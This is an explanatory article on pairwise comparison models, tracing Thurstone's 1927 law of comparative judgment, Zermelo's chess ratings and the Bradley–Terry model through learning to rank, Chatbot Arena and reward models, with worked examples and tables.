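# Pairwise comparison models, from Thurstone and Bradley–Terry through learning to rank to reward models

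## How pairwise comparisons are turned into scores

A pairwise comparison model is a statistical model that turns many answers to the question "which of these two is better?" into one number for each item. Psychologists, chess federations, search engines and AI laboratories use these models, most of which are based on a formula from the 1920s.

Pairwise comparisons have been used for very different material. The Chicago psychologist Thurstone, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, gave 266 students a list of 171 pairs of offences and asked them to underline the more serious offence in each pair. In chess, the result of a game serves as the comparison, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the Bradley–Terry model, the best known of the family, to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Burges, Shaked and colleagues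 (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, trained a search ranking program on pairs of web pages, using which page in each pair suited a query better. They derived these comparisons from grades of 1 to 5 that judges had given to single pages. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website that collects comparisons directly from visitors, who type any prompt, read the answers of two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site had about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total at over 3 million.

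### Why people compare instead of grading

Grading needs a scale that every grader understands in the same way. Chiang and colleagues chose comparison because they saw no practical way to hold so many different users to one grading rubric. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that graders have biases that may shift over time, and that some mark generously and others cautiously. Comparison avoids part of this problem, since a rater who gives every item two points too many still puts the same item first. Correcting the scale afterwards is laborious. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) cites an image-quality project in which researchers ran eight extra experiments to bring the scores from seven sessions onto one scale.

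Asking people to compare two items can produce fewer errors than asking them to grade each one, even though a comparison yields only a single bit and can be derived from two grades. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment had 100 participants, who were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups. Direct comparison had the lower error rate in all seven tasks. The error was 17% against 46% for distances between cities, and 6% against 18% for the areas of circles. Direct comparison was also faster in every task, though each answer covered two items, which may explain part of the time saved.

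Comparison's advantage was smallest for advertising taglines, the task closest to a matter of taste, where the error rates were 29% and 31%. Taglines have no correct answer, so "error" there means disagreement between participants, as it does for the relevance of search results (22% against 27%). The experiments support comparison strongly for perception and estimation, and more weakly for preference. Shah and colleagues also found that the final estimates from both methods improve at the same rate as answers accumulate, so comparison is more accurate only if its noise per answer is low enough to make up for each answer providing only one bit.

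Comparing every pair of n items takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so Thurstone's 19 offences required 171 questions. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of how to evaluate computer-generated gestures, recommends ratings instead when there are more than three conditions to compare in full. It also warns that a "poor" method will beat a "very poor" one by a wide margin and still be poor. A model with one score per item reduces the number of comparisons needed, because comparisons of A with B and of B with C also give information about A and C. However, scores based only on comparisons still don't show whether any item is good in absolute terms.

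### The common form

The model gives each item a latent score s, an unobserved number used only to explain the comparisons. Different fields call this score strength, utility, relevance or reward.

A link function F then turns the difference of two scores into a probability:

P(i beats j) = F(s_i − s_j)

F rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, so two items with equal scores have an even chance. The usual choice is the logistic function,

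σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where e is about 2.718. With this link the model is the Bradley–Terry model. Its meaning is easiest to see in odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Under the logistic link the log-odds that i beats j are exactly s_i − s_j. Many texts write the same model with positive strengths, as *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) does: P(i beats j) = w_i/(w_i + w_j), where the score s is the logarithm of the strength w.

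The curve of the normal distribution also works as a link, and Thurstone built his law of comparative judgment on it in 1927. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two links usually give very similar fits. The links correspond to different assumptions about noise. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe each rater as adding a personal bias to the true score of each item and picking the item with the larger sum. The result is the Bradley–Terry model if the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, and Thurstone's model if it follows a normal distribution.

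The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the outcomes that actually occurred. If the comparisons are independent once the scores are fixed, the likelihood is a product with one factor σ(s_winner − s_loser) for each comparison. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that this step also requires that the choice of which items to compare not depend on how good they are. Chatbot Arena deliberately breaks this condition by showing closely matched models more often, since those are the uncertain pairs. It then weights each vote by the inverse of the pair's chance of selection.

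Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, the pairwise logistic loss:

loss = Σ −log σ(s_winner − s_loser)

Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make this sum as small as possible.

Fang and colleagues count n(n − 1)/2 separate probabilities for n items, which the model reproduces from n − 1 free numbers. For Thurstone's 19 offences, that means 171 probabilities from 18 numbers. Scores cannot represent every pattern, however. They cannot represent rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one rival and loses to the other.

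### A worked example

If item A has score 1 and item B has score 0, the gap is 1, and the model predicts that A will win with probability σ(1) = 0.731. If A wins, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If A loses, which has probability 1 − 0.731 = 0.269, the loss is −log 0.269 = 1.313.

Gradient descent is usually used to reduce the loss. It changes each score a little in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to the slope. The size of the slope with respect to the score gap is one minus the probability that the model gave to the observed outcome. If the model gave A a 0.731 probability of winning, a win for A produces a slope of size 0.269 and widens the gap, while a loss produces a slope of size 0.731 and narrows it. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, compares these slopes to forces that push the winner up and the loser down with equal strength.

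| Score gap, A minus B | Probability that A wins | Loss if A wins | Push if A wins | Loss if A loses | Push if A loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

Under the logistic loss, an expected result changes the scores little and a surprising one changes them a lot, but the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference never exceeds 1 in size. This limits the influence of any single wrong label. Burges and colleagues expected this loss to handle noisy labels better than squared error, whose slope keeps growing with the error.

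Fitting stops when the upward pushes from A's wins balance the downward pushes from its losses. Suppose A and B play 1,000 games and A wins 731. At a gap of 1, the model predicts that A wins with probability 0.731, so each win contributes a push of 0.269 and each loss a push of 0.731 in the other direction. The wins add up to 731 × 0.269, about 197, and the losses to 269 × 0.731, also about 197. The gap therefore stays at 1, where the predicted probability equals A's observed share of wins.

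### No natural zero, and a unit that comes from the noise

If A's score were 101 and B's were 100, the gap would still be 1, so every probability, loss and push in the example would stay the same. Because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the model's predictions, the data can't determine where zero is, and whoever fits the model has to set it by convention. Thurstone set zero at vagrancy, the offence his students judged least serious. Chiang and colleagues set one language model's score to 0. Another common convention is to make all the scores sum to zero.

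A score of 0 or 100 therefore does not show whether an item is good. Chatbot Arena lets visitors vote that "both are bad", a judgment that a difference between two scores cannot represent.

Shah and colleagues require that a chain of comparisons connect every item to every other. Without such a chain, the items fall into separate groups, each group's scores have their own arbitrary constant, and scores from different groups are not comparable. A search engine that compares pages only within one query has such groups, but this does no harm because the engine never has to rank pages from different queries against each other.

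The unit of the scores is also a convention, and it depends on the noise. A more general logistic link is σ((s_i − s_j)/b), where b measures how noisy the comparisons are. Doubling all the scores and b leaves every probability unchanged, so the data cannot determine b and the scale of the scores separately. Sun and colleagues absorb b into the scores, which amounts to setting it to 1. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone used the spread of the judgments as the unit of measurement. Chess uses a smaller unit, so a gap of 1 in the example above is about 174 points on the Elo scale.

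The gap between two items' scores measures how reliably a particular group of judges tells them apart. If careful and careless raters judge the same two items, the careful ones agree more often, so the model fits a larger gap to their answers. When gaps differ between studies, the difference may therefore come from the raters rather than the items.

### Free scores and scores computed from features

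In the simplest version, each item has a free score, which can be adjusted during fitting without changing the others. The offences in Thurstone's study and the language models on Chatbot Arena are scored this way. The method needs many comparisons per item. Sun and colleagues cite later Chatbot Arena figures of 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In theory, the number of comparisons must grow at least in proportion to N log N for N items.

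Fitting a separate score for each item is not feasible when the items are web pages or pieces of text. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. In the data for a typical reward model, each answer appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. A score fitted this way would depend on a single win or loss, and a new answer would have no score.

The remedy is to compute the score from a list of the item's features, x, as s = f(x), where f is a function with adjustable parameters. Sports statisticians do this when they estimate a new team's strength from its line-up or funding. Sun and colleagues trace the idea to a 1973 paper by Springall, in which f was a weighted sum of the features. With that choice of f, the model is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two items' features. Burges and colleagues replaced the weighted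 sum with a neural network, and reward models do the same.

The link, the likelihood and the loss stay the same, and so does the push of 0.269 or 0.731, but the push now acts on the parameters of f instead of on the two scores. One comparison therefore shifts the scores of every item with similar features, including items nobody has compared. This makes prediction possible, but it also introduces a new source of error. If two answers differ in a way that the features do not capture, f gives them the same score whatever the raters say. Fang and colleagues describe mixed models that add a feature term to a free score, for instance to allow for home advantage in sport.

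### Measuring, sorting and maximising

People put the finished scores to different uses, and the uses demand different things of the model.

Thurstone wanted to measure the distances between offences, so that he could tell whether two offences were further apart than two others. These distances depend on the link function, and a different one would space the same offences somewhat differently.

A search engine needs only the order of the pages, so any transformation of the scores that preserves their order gives the same list of results. Burges, Ragno and Le, in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, observe that the standard measures of search quality depend on the scores only through the sorted order. A model can therefore sort pages perfectly even if its probabilities are badly wrong.

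Training a language model against a reward model means maximising the score. Sun and colleagues argue that the order of the scores is still enough here, since the aim is to find the good answer. That is true for picking the best of several finished answers, but training that raises an average score also depends on the gaps between scores. Suppose three answers score 0, 1 and 2. A policy, meaning the model under training, that gives the best and the worst answer equally often averages 1, the same as a policy that always gives the middle one. If the top score rises to 10, the order is unchanged, but the first policy now averages 5 while the second still averages 1. Maximising the score also moves the policy away from the answers that raters compared and towards whatever scores highest, and some of those answers score highly only because f is wrong about them.

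Thurstone's 1927 scale, Zermelo's work on chess tournaments and Luce's choice axiom belong mostly to the history of measurement. In the 2000s, web search and product recommendation systems used the same form of model to rank results and products. Later work, first on video clips and then on language models, trained systems to increase the score. Researchers have more recently asked what a single score can mean when raters disagree, and whether a different loss function would work better.

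## Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, 1927

Louis Thurstone taught psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical quantities, at the University of Chicago. In its standard experiment, a person repeatedly lifts two weights and says which is heavier. The experimenter knows the weights and measures how the share of correct answers depends on the difference between them. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone recalls that he found it more interesting to ask students which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, or which of two offences was more serious.

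No instrument measures the seriousness of an offence as a balance measures weight. The experimenter has only the share of answers that call one offence more serious than another, and must work out from these shares both where the offences lie on a scale and how finely people can tell them apart. Thurstone wanted a theory that would let someone calculate some of the shares in the table from the others. A regression formula could also have done this, but he rejected it because it would not have explained why people answer as they do.

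### From impressions to distances

People who compare the same two things on different occasions do not always give the same answer. Thurstone supposed that an item produces an impression each time someone considers it, and that this impression varies. He called this impression a "discriminal process", a term he chose in *Psychophysical Analysis* to avoid making claims about sensations or brain states. The most common impression gives the item's score, s. Thurstone called the standard deviation of the impressions, σ, the item's discriminal dispersion, which is large for an ambiguous item.

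In any single judgment, the item with the larger impression wins. If both impressions follow a normal distribution, so does their difference. Its average is s_1 − s_2 and its standard deviation is

σ_diff = √(σ_1² + σ_2² − 2rσ_1σ_2)

where r is the correlation between the two impressions in the same judgment. The share of judgments that put item 1 above item 2 is the part of this bell curve that lies above zero:

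P(1 beats 2) = Φ((s_1 − s_2)/σ_diff)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. Statisticians call its inverse the probit, and so this is the probit link. The law of comparative judgment is the same equation solved for the distance. If x_12 is the number for which Φ(x_12) equals the observed share, then

s_1 − s_2 = x_12 √(σ_1² + σ_2² − 2rσ_1σ_2)

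Thurstone denied that the normal curve was an assumption, at least for a single judge. A scale of seriousness has to be constructed, so the psychologist may stretch or compress parts of it until the impressions of one item form a normal curve. The same adjustments must then produce a normal curve for every other item, which can fail. *A Mental Unit of Measurement* therefore describes the normal distribution as tested for and "not blindly assumed". Because nobody observes the impressions directly, the test is whether a few scores reproduce a large table of shares.

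### The five cases

The full law has too many unknowns to solve for, because each new pair adds its own correlation. Thurstone therefore set out five cases, each simpler than the last.

| Case | Added assumption | Distance s_1 − s_2 |
|---|---|---|
| I | One person judges every pair many times, and r is the same for all pairs | x_12 √(σ_1² + σ_2² − 2rσ_1σ_2) |
| II | Many people judge every pair once, and impressions are normal across the group | the same |
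| III | r is zero | x_12 √(σ_1² + σ_2²) |
| IV | The dispersions differ only a little | 0.707 x_12 (σ_1 + σ_2) |
| V | All dispersions equal σ | 1.414 x_12 σ |

With one r for the whole series, n items leave 2n − 1 unknowns and provide n(n − 1)/2 equations. Four items are too few because they give six equations for seven unknowns. Five items give ten equations for nine unknowns.

Setting r to zero means that the impression of one item has no influence on the impression of the other. Thurstone saw two ways this could be wrong. A judge in a generous mood rates both items highly, which makes r positive, while contrast between the items pushes the impressions apart, which makes r negative. He thought the contrast was slight for complex things such as handwriting, and he considered it safe to set r to zero.

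Case V's assumption that the two impressions are uncorrelated is not always safe. Suppose people compare a theft of $100 with an otherwise identical theft of $101, and 99% call the second more serious. Case V puts the two crimes 3.3 dispersions apart, a very large gap, although hardly anyone would think they differ much in seriousness. The full law includes the correlation r between the impressions, which arises here because a judge's feelings about theft affect both. With r at 0.99, the same 99% gives a gap of only 0.33 dispersions.

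Assuming equal dispersions can also mislead. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C, in which each dispersion is 1.5 times the one before. The same share of judges, 71%, prefers B to A and C to B, yet one gap is 1.5 times the other. Under Case V, the two gaps would be equal. Thurstone warned against using Case V without an experimental test, and expected Case IV to be the most useful. He also recognised Case V in earlier work by the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who had scaled handwriting and children's drawings by the same procedure without stating a theory for it. Case V was nevertheless the version that lasted, probably because it needs only a table of the normal curve and some addition.

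### An example, and the logistic link

If 84% of judges call offence A more serious than offence B, x is 0.99. Case V then places A 0.99 units above B if the unit is the standard deviation of the difference, or 1.41 units above B if the unit is a single item's dispersion. Thurstone used both units in 1927, so his numbers from different papers are not directly comparable.

The logistic link gives a gap of 1.66 for the same 84%, because the odds are 0.84/0.16 = 5.25 and the natural logarithm of 5.25 is 1.66. Most of the difference between 0.99 and 1.66 is a change of unit, but not all of it, because the ratio of the two gaps varies with the share of judges.

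| Share choosing A | Gap, normal link | Gap, logistic link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.13 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 0.85 | 1.62 |
| 84% | 0.99 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 4.60 | 1.98 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 6.91 | 2.24 |

For win probabilities between 50% and about 84%, logistic score differences are nearly a constant multiple of Thurstone's, between 1.6 and 1.7. Beyond 95% the two models diverge because the normal curve has thinner tails, so upsets become rare more quickly in Thurstone's model as the score difference grows.

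The normal and logistic links are seldom distinguishable in ordinary data. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, each with 84% of the votes. For A against C, the normal link predicts 97.7% and the logistic 96.5%. Among 266 judges, the number in Thurstone's study, that is about six dissenters against nine, a difference that could easily arise by chance. For A against D, the normal link predicts one dissenter in about 700 judges and the logistic one in 146. Among 266 judges, that is fewer than one dissenter against about two, so a couple of careless answers would be enough to hide the difference.

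A careless answer can also distort the normal fit more than the logistic one. If a judge picks D over A, the slope of the loss under the normal link is about 3.3 per unit of Thurstone's scale, and it grows as the gap widens. Under the logistic link, the slope never exceeds about 1.7 in the same unit. Thurstone fitted his scales by averaging rather than by minimising a loss, but he had a similar problem with extreme shares and proposed giving them less weight. Under his formula, a share of 55% gets about nine times the weight of a share of 99%.

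A share of 100% has no finite x. Trynes (1993), in *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons*, encountered this problem when 78 New Zealand students and soldiers compared ten crimes ranging from murder to possession of cannabis. So many pairs produced unanimous or nearly unanimous answers that Trynes had to use a variant of Case V designed for incomplete tables. The logistic link has the same problem, since the logarithm of infinite odds is also infinite.

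Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1990 result by Stern that shows how closely the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models are related. Two sides play a game in which each scores at random moments, at its own steady rate, and the first to reach k points wins. When k is 1, the chances of winning follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and as k grows they approach those of Thurstone's model.

### Nineteen offences

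The offences in the study of social values ranged from vagrancy, libel and smuggling to kidnapping, rape and homicide. Thurstone gave his 266 students a sheet of definitions, because some students in the preliminary trials had not known all the terms. He told them to underline one offence in every pair, even if they had to guess. No pair had more than five omissions.

75.4% of the students thought forgery more serious than bootlegging, which converts to an x of 0.69. Thurstone converted every share this way and averaged the results for each offence across its comparisons with the others. The differences between these averages are the distances between offences on the scale.

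Rape ranked as the most serious offence, followed by homicide. All four sex offences on the list ranked above every property offence. For example, seduction scored 2.273 and forgery 1.562, on a scale where vagrancy is 0 and the unit is the standard deviation of the difference.

When the students compared the two offences directly, however, 56% called homicide more serious than rape. The scale places rape higher because each offence's position is an average over many comparisons, and rape was rated more serious than homicide relative to the other offences. Thurstone thought the reversal might be due to chance, which is reasonable given such a small majority.

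*Methodological Aspects of Measuring Preferences Using the Rank and Thurstone Scale* (Dębicka, Mazurek and Ostasiewicz, 2022) reports a similar case from a Polish study in which 219 students compared ten offences in pairs. Although 67% judged paedophile acts more serious than violent rape, the Case V scale puts the two practically level, with rape marginally the more serious. This is because rape was judged more serious than assault and kidnapping by wider margins than paedophile acts were. Chance cannot explain the 67% majority, which is more than five standard errors from an even split. No pair of positions on the Case V scale could match both that majority and the comparisons with the other offences.

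In *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, Thurstone described what he called the additive criterion, which requires the distance between any two items on the line to agree, within error, with the distance estimated by comparing those two directly. If 84% put A above B and 69% put B above C, the gaps of 0.99 and 0.50 add up to 1.49, so about 93% should put A above C. He refused to call anything that failed this test a measurement, and he took passing it as evidence that the items lie along one dimension.

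Thurstone checked his model against his own data on the seriousness of offences. For the check he dropped the assumption of equal dispersions, which he had made only to get the scores, and estimated a separate dispersion for each offence. He then predicted that 83% of the judges would call seduction more serious than forgery, and 82% had done so. Some predictions missed by 6 or 7 percentage points, and occasionally one missed by 8 or 9. With 266 judges, chance alone should produce a miss of 8 points or more in one or two of the 171 pairs, so the model fits fairly well.

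It is weaker as evidence for Case V. With equal dispersions, the same two scores would have predicted 76% for seduction over forgery, so the separate dispersions account for much of the agreement in that pair. Thurstone also checked the scale against the same answers he had built it from. He never ran the test he had first imagined, which was to erase shares from the table and use the theory to restore them.

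### How stable the scale is

In *Influence of Motion Pictures on Children's Attitudes*, Thurstone used repeated paired comparisons to test whether a film changed children's attitudes. In May 1929, 240 schoolchildren in Mendota, Illinois, compared 13 kinds of offender in pairs and underlined the one in each pair who deserved the heavier punishment. A week later they saw *Street of Chance*, a film about a gambler, and repeated the task the next morning. They now judged gambling much more serious, while the scores for the other twelve offenders hardly changed. A second film, about bootlegging, produced no change among 254 children in another town.

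The experiment had no control group, but the twelve steady scores make it unlikely that the children were answering at random or had become stricter in general. Thurstone thought the film had partly changed the children's idea of what gambling was, in which case they weren't judging quite the same item twice.

He also noticed that the second set of scores had a slightly smaller spread, 0.95 times that of the first. He attributed this to boredom, since bored children answer more erratically and noisier answers shrink the gaps between scores. He rescaled the second set to match the first and suggested that the correction could be used to measure boredom.

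Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the original 171 pairs of offences, with the same definitions, to 260 college students. Vagrancy was still at the bottom, but homicide had replaced rape at the top, and bootlegging and seduction had fallen. Stone calls the similarity between the two scales remarkable, but the correlation of 0.51 indicates a modest resemblance, with the 1927 scores accounting for about a quarter of the variation in the later ones. Researchers still build new scales of this kind. Shao and Crano (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Crime Severity*, had 227 people compare nine offences.

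### Many judges in place of one

Thurstone derived the law for one person who judges the same pair hundreds of times, but his data came from 266 people who judged each pair once. He called this substitution "a weak point in the argument".

Pooling answers from many judges hides the difference between hesitation within each person and disagreement between people. In one imaginary group, every judge finds A and B hard to separate and would choose A on 84 occasions out of 100. In another, 84 judges in 100 would always choose A and the other 16 would always choose B. If each judge is asked once, both groups give the same 84% for A, and Case V assigns the same gap between A and B. Reward models that pool the answers of many raters also treat disagreement between people as if it were hesitation within one person.

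Thurstone defended the step by pointing out that the shares did not fit an even spread of opinions and that the final scores predicted the answers well. Both facts support a roughly normal spread of judgments across the group, but they don't show where the spread comes from, since settled opinions that differ from person to person could produce the same curve.

Thurstone knew that the assumption of a normal curve could fail as well. In 1927 he considered it safe for a group that was not "split in some curious way with prejudices". By the 1950s he thought it almost certainly wrong for some items, and his examples were artichokes, oysters and corn bread. If half of a group loves oysters, the other half can't stand them and everyone quite likes corn bread, the vote between the two foods is even and the estimated gap between them is zero, although each person has a strong preference. His remedy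 was to assume only that one person's repeated judgments vary normally. Researchers can then test whether opinions across the group form one hump or two, but each person has to answer the same questions several times.

### Seriousness as judged

A scale made from votes records what the voters think. If the students underestimated the harm that embezzlement does, their scale puts embezzlement in the wrong place, and adding more students with the same opinion would only make the estimate of that wrong position more precise.

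On his first page, Thurstone defined seriousness as "seriousness as judged" and accepted that the judgments might be quite wrong by an objective standard. He disclaimed any startling discovery about crime, but claimed that judgments full of opinion, bias and strong feeling are still regular enough for one set of numbers to summarise 171 shares. In an essay also called *The Measurement of Value*, he recalls colleagues who were sure that any such attempt would measure only the trivial. The fit of the offences scale is fair evidence against the view that such judgments are too disorderly to measure, but it doesn't show whether the students were right.

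The concession matters more when someone wants to act on the numbers. Trynes argues that courts and legislators need such scales as a reference for setting punishments in line with public opinion. The public's view is the right thing to measure for that purpose, provided that the raters resemble the public, which university students and soldiers may not. Matching punishments to actual harm would require other evidence.

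The wording of the items is a problem for both purposes. In a second experiment, Trynes replaced single words such as "murder" with one- or two-sentence descriptions of a milder and a graver version of each crime, and 51 people compared them. Greater harm to the victim systematically moved a crime up the scale. A court therefore cannot infer from the score of a one-word offence how seriously the public would take a particular case. People agreed with one another about as much as they had over the single words, which Trynes took as a sign that they do not picture a specific scenario when they judge how serious a crime is.

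## Zermelo's chess tournaments and the Bradley–Terry model

Thurstone's students had each judged every pair of offences, so his table of answers had no gaps. Chess results are often incomplete. In a round robin, every player meets every other player the same number of times, and the organisers can rank the players by their wins. *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001), the English translation of a paper by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, begins by noting that chess tournaments of his time always took this form, usually with two games for each pair. According to *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* (David and Edwards, 2001), Zermelo was concerned with tournaments that lack this balance. A player who withdraws halfway has fewer chances to win than one who stays, and a player who meets mostly weak opponents wins more easily. Zermelo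 wanted to rate players fairly from whatever games had taken place.

He gave each player a positive number p, the playing strength, and assumed that

P(i beats j) = p_i/(p_i + p_j)

A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. If the score s is the logarithm of p, this formula is the logistic link. Glickman points out in *Introductory note to 1928* that Zermelo simply asserted the formula, although Thurstone had just used the normal curve for the same purpose.

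Zermelo estimated the players' strengths by finding the values that make the tournament's actual results most probable. Statisticians call this method maximum likelihood. It was new at the time, and R. A. Fisher had developed it between 1912 and 1925. Glickman cannot tell whether Zermelo knew Fisher's papers, and suggests that Zermelo may have taken the idea from statistical mechanics.

Zermelo tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924, scaling the strengths to add up to 100. Emanuel Lasker, a mathematician and former world champion, had won the tournament. In 1929 he wrote to Zermelo that nobody had used probability theory for this problem before.

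The publisher's record dates Zermelo's German original, *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, to 1929, but Glickman uses 1928, as do Hamilton and colleagues.

### Bradley and Terry, 1952

Hardly anyone who worked on paired comparisons noticed Zermelo's paper. The earliest citation Glickman could find in that field dates from 1955, and David and Edwards write that statisticians in general learned of it only in the mid-1960s, from two mathematicians at the University of Alberta.

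By then the model was named after Ralph Bradley, a statistician at Virginia Tech, and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 in a paper on "incomplete block designs". In the design of experiments, a block is a set of treatments that someone compares under the same conditions, such as the dishes that one taster tries at one sitting. A taster who tries ten dishes soon tires, so the experimenter may put only some of the treatments in each block, which makes the design incomplete. The smallest block that allows a comparison contains two treatments, and an experiment made of such blocks has the same structure as an uneven chess tournament.

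Bradley and Terry advised experimenters to compare treatments by the logarithms of their strengths, because these logarithms lie on a linear scale. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes the passage.

Hamilton and colleagues describe the rediscovery as independent, though the evidence is indirect, mainly a missing citation. In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford also derived part of Zermelo's results, citing neither Zermelo nor Bradley and Terry. Two years later the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula from an axiom about choice.

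### Expected wins equal actual wins

Let c_ij be the number of times that i beat j, n_ij the number of games between them, and C_i the total number of games that i won. The likelihood contains one factor p_i/(p_i + p_j) for every win of i over j. Its logarithm is

log L = Σ_i C_i log p_i − Σ_pairs n_ij log(p_i + p_j)

At the maximum, the slope with respect to each strength is zero:

C_i/p_i − Σ_j n_ij/(p_i + p_j) = 0

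Multiplying by p_i gives

C_i = Σ_j n_ij p_i/(p_i + p_j)

The left side is the number of games that i won, and the right side is i's expected number of wins in the same fixtures under the model. The maximum likelihood strengths are therefore those at which every player's expected total equals the actual total. With two players, this is the balance described earlier, where a gap of 1 fits a player who wins 731 games out of 1,000.

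In a complete round robin, this equation implies that the players' strengths are in the same order as their win totals. Suppose that i is stronger than j. Then i has more expected wins than j, both against every third player and in the games between the two. Because expected and actual totals are equal, i must have won more games. It follows that players with equal totals have equal strengths. The model therefore keeps the ranking by wins and adds only the distances between players. According to Glickman, Zermelo proved that the two orders match, and Ford later proved it independently.

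The results appear in the formula for log L only through the totals C_i, so for a given set of fixtures, the fitted strengths depend on how many wins each player has and not on whom they beat. Hamilton and colleagues illustrate this with three teams, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If all three results are reversed, every team still has the same number of wins, so the fitted strengths stay the same.

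A win over the champion thus counts for no more than a win over the weakest player, if the player met both. Under the logistic link, the extra credit for beating the champion exactly equals the extra penalty for losing to the weakest player. Under Thurstone's normal link the two need not be equal, because an upset's effect on the estimated rating keeps growing as the gap between the players widens. Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber proved in 1963 that, among models based on score differences, only Zermelo's always ranks a round robin by total wins.

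This result gives a reason for the formula that Zermelo had merely asserted. Fang and colleagues mention another reason, from work on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Many different tables of winning probabilities would reproduce the players' totals. The Bradley–Terry table has the highest entropy, so using it means assuming as little as possible beyond those totals. Both arguments support the model as a summary of wins and losses, but they don't show that real players or judges behave as it predicts.

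### Solving the equations for four teams

The equations have no general solution in closed form, because each strength depends on all the others. Zermelo solved them by repetition. He rearranged the equation for each player as

p_i ← C_i / Σ_j [n_ij/(p_i + p_j)]

One starts with any positive strengths, substitutes them into the right side of the equation to get a new p_i, and does the same for every player in turn. Each pass raises the likelihood, and the strengths converge.

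Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, found a faster version by grouping the terms differently:

p_i ← Σ_j [c_ij p_j/(p_i + p_j)] / Σ_j [c_ji/(p_i + p_j)]

The numerator adds up i's wins, weighting each one by the probability that i would have lost that game. The denominator contains only i's losses. When the strengths stop changing, they satisfy the same equation as Zermelo's.

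Suppose that four teams play 22 games with these results:

| Team | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Wins over D | Total wins | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| B | 3 | – | 5 | 0 | 8 | 13 |
| C | 0 | 3 | – | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 3 | – | 7 | 9 |

B has the most wins, but it has also played the most games. A never met C, and B never met D.

Newman's version can start with all four strengths at 1, so that every p_j/(p_i + p_j) is one half. A has three wins and seven losses, so its new strength is 1.5/3.5 = 0.429. The calculation for B uses this new value and gives 3.4/2.9 = 1.172. C then comes to 0.557 and D to 1.694. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so we can divide all four by their geometric mean, which makes 1 the strength of an average team.

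| Team | Share of games won | Zermelo, one pass | Newman, one pass | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.683 | 0.516 | 0.640 |
| B | 62% | 1.278 | 1.413 | 1.043 |
| C | 33% | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.660 |
| D | 78% | 1.452 | 2.041 | 2.270 |

After about a dozen passes, Newman's version converges to the strengths in the last column. D is well ahead of B, although B won more games. The expected win totals confirm the fit. For example, B is expected to win 62.0% of its 5 games against A and 61.2% of its 8 games against C, for a total of 8.0 wins, which matches its actual total.

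The model gives D a probability of 2.270/(2.270 + 1.043) = 0.685 of beating B, although the two never met. The evidence comes from their shared opponents, because odds multiply along a chain under the Bradley–Terry model. D beat A by four games to one and A lost to B by two games to three, so the route through A gives odds of 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7 to 1, that D beats B. The route through C gives 3 × 3/5, or 1.8 to 1. The fitted odds of 2.2 to 1 lie between them.

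The usual large-sample approximation gives this figure a 95% interval from about 0.24 to 0.94, so 22 games are too few to tell which of the two teams is better.

### How much faster, and why

Newman tested both versions on artificial data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games. Zermelo's version took an average of 1,270 passes to settle and Newman's took 12. The gain was smaller on real data. Zermelo's version took 911 passes and Newman's took 22 on data from a study of 9,097 photographs of faces, in which people judged which of two faces looked older. For plays in American football, the numbers were 49 and 15.

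Newman updated one strength at a time and used each new value immediately. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, show that the method's speed depends on updating this way, and that updating all strengths together can prevent it from converging.

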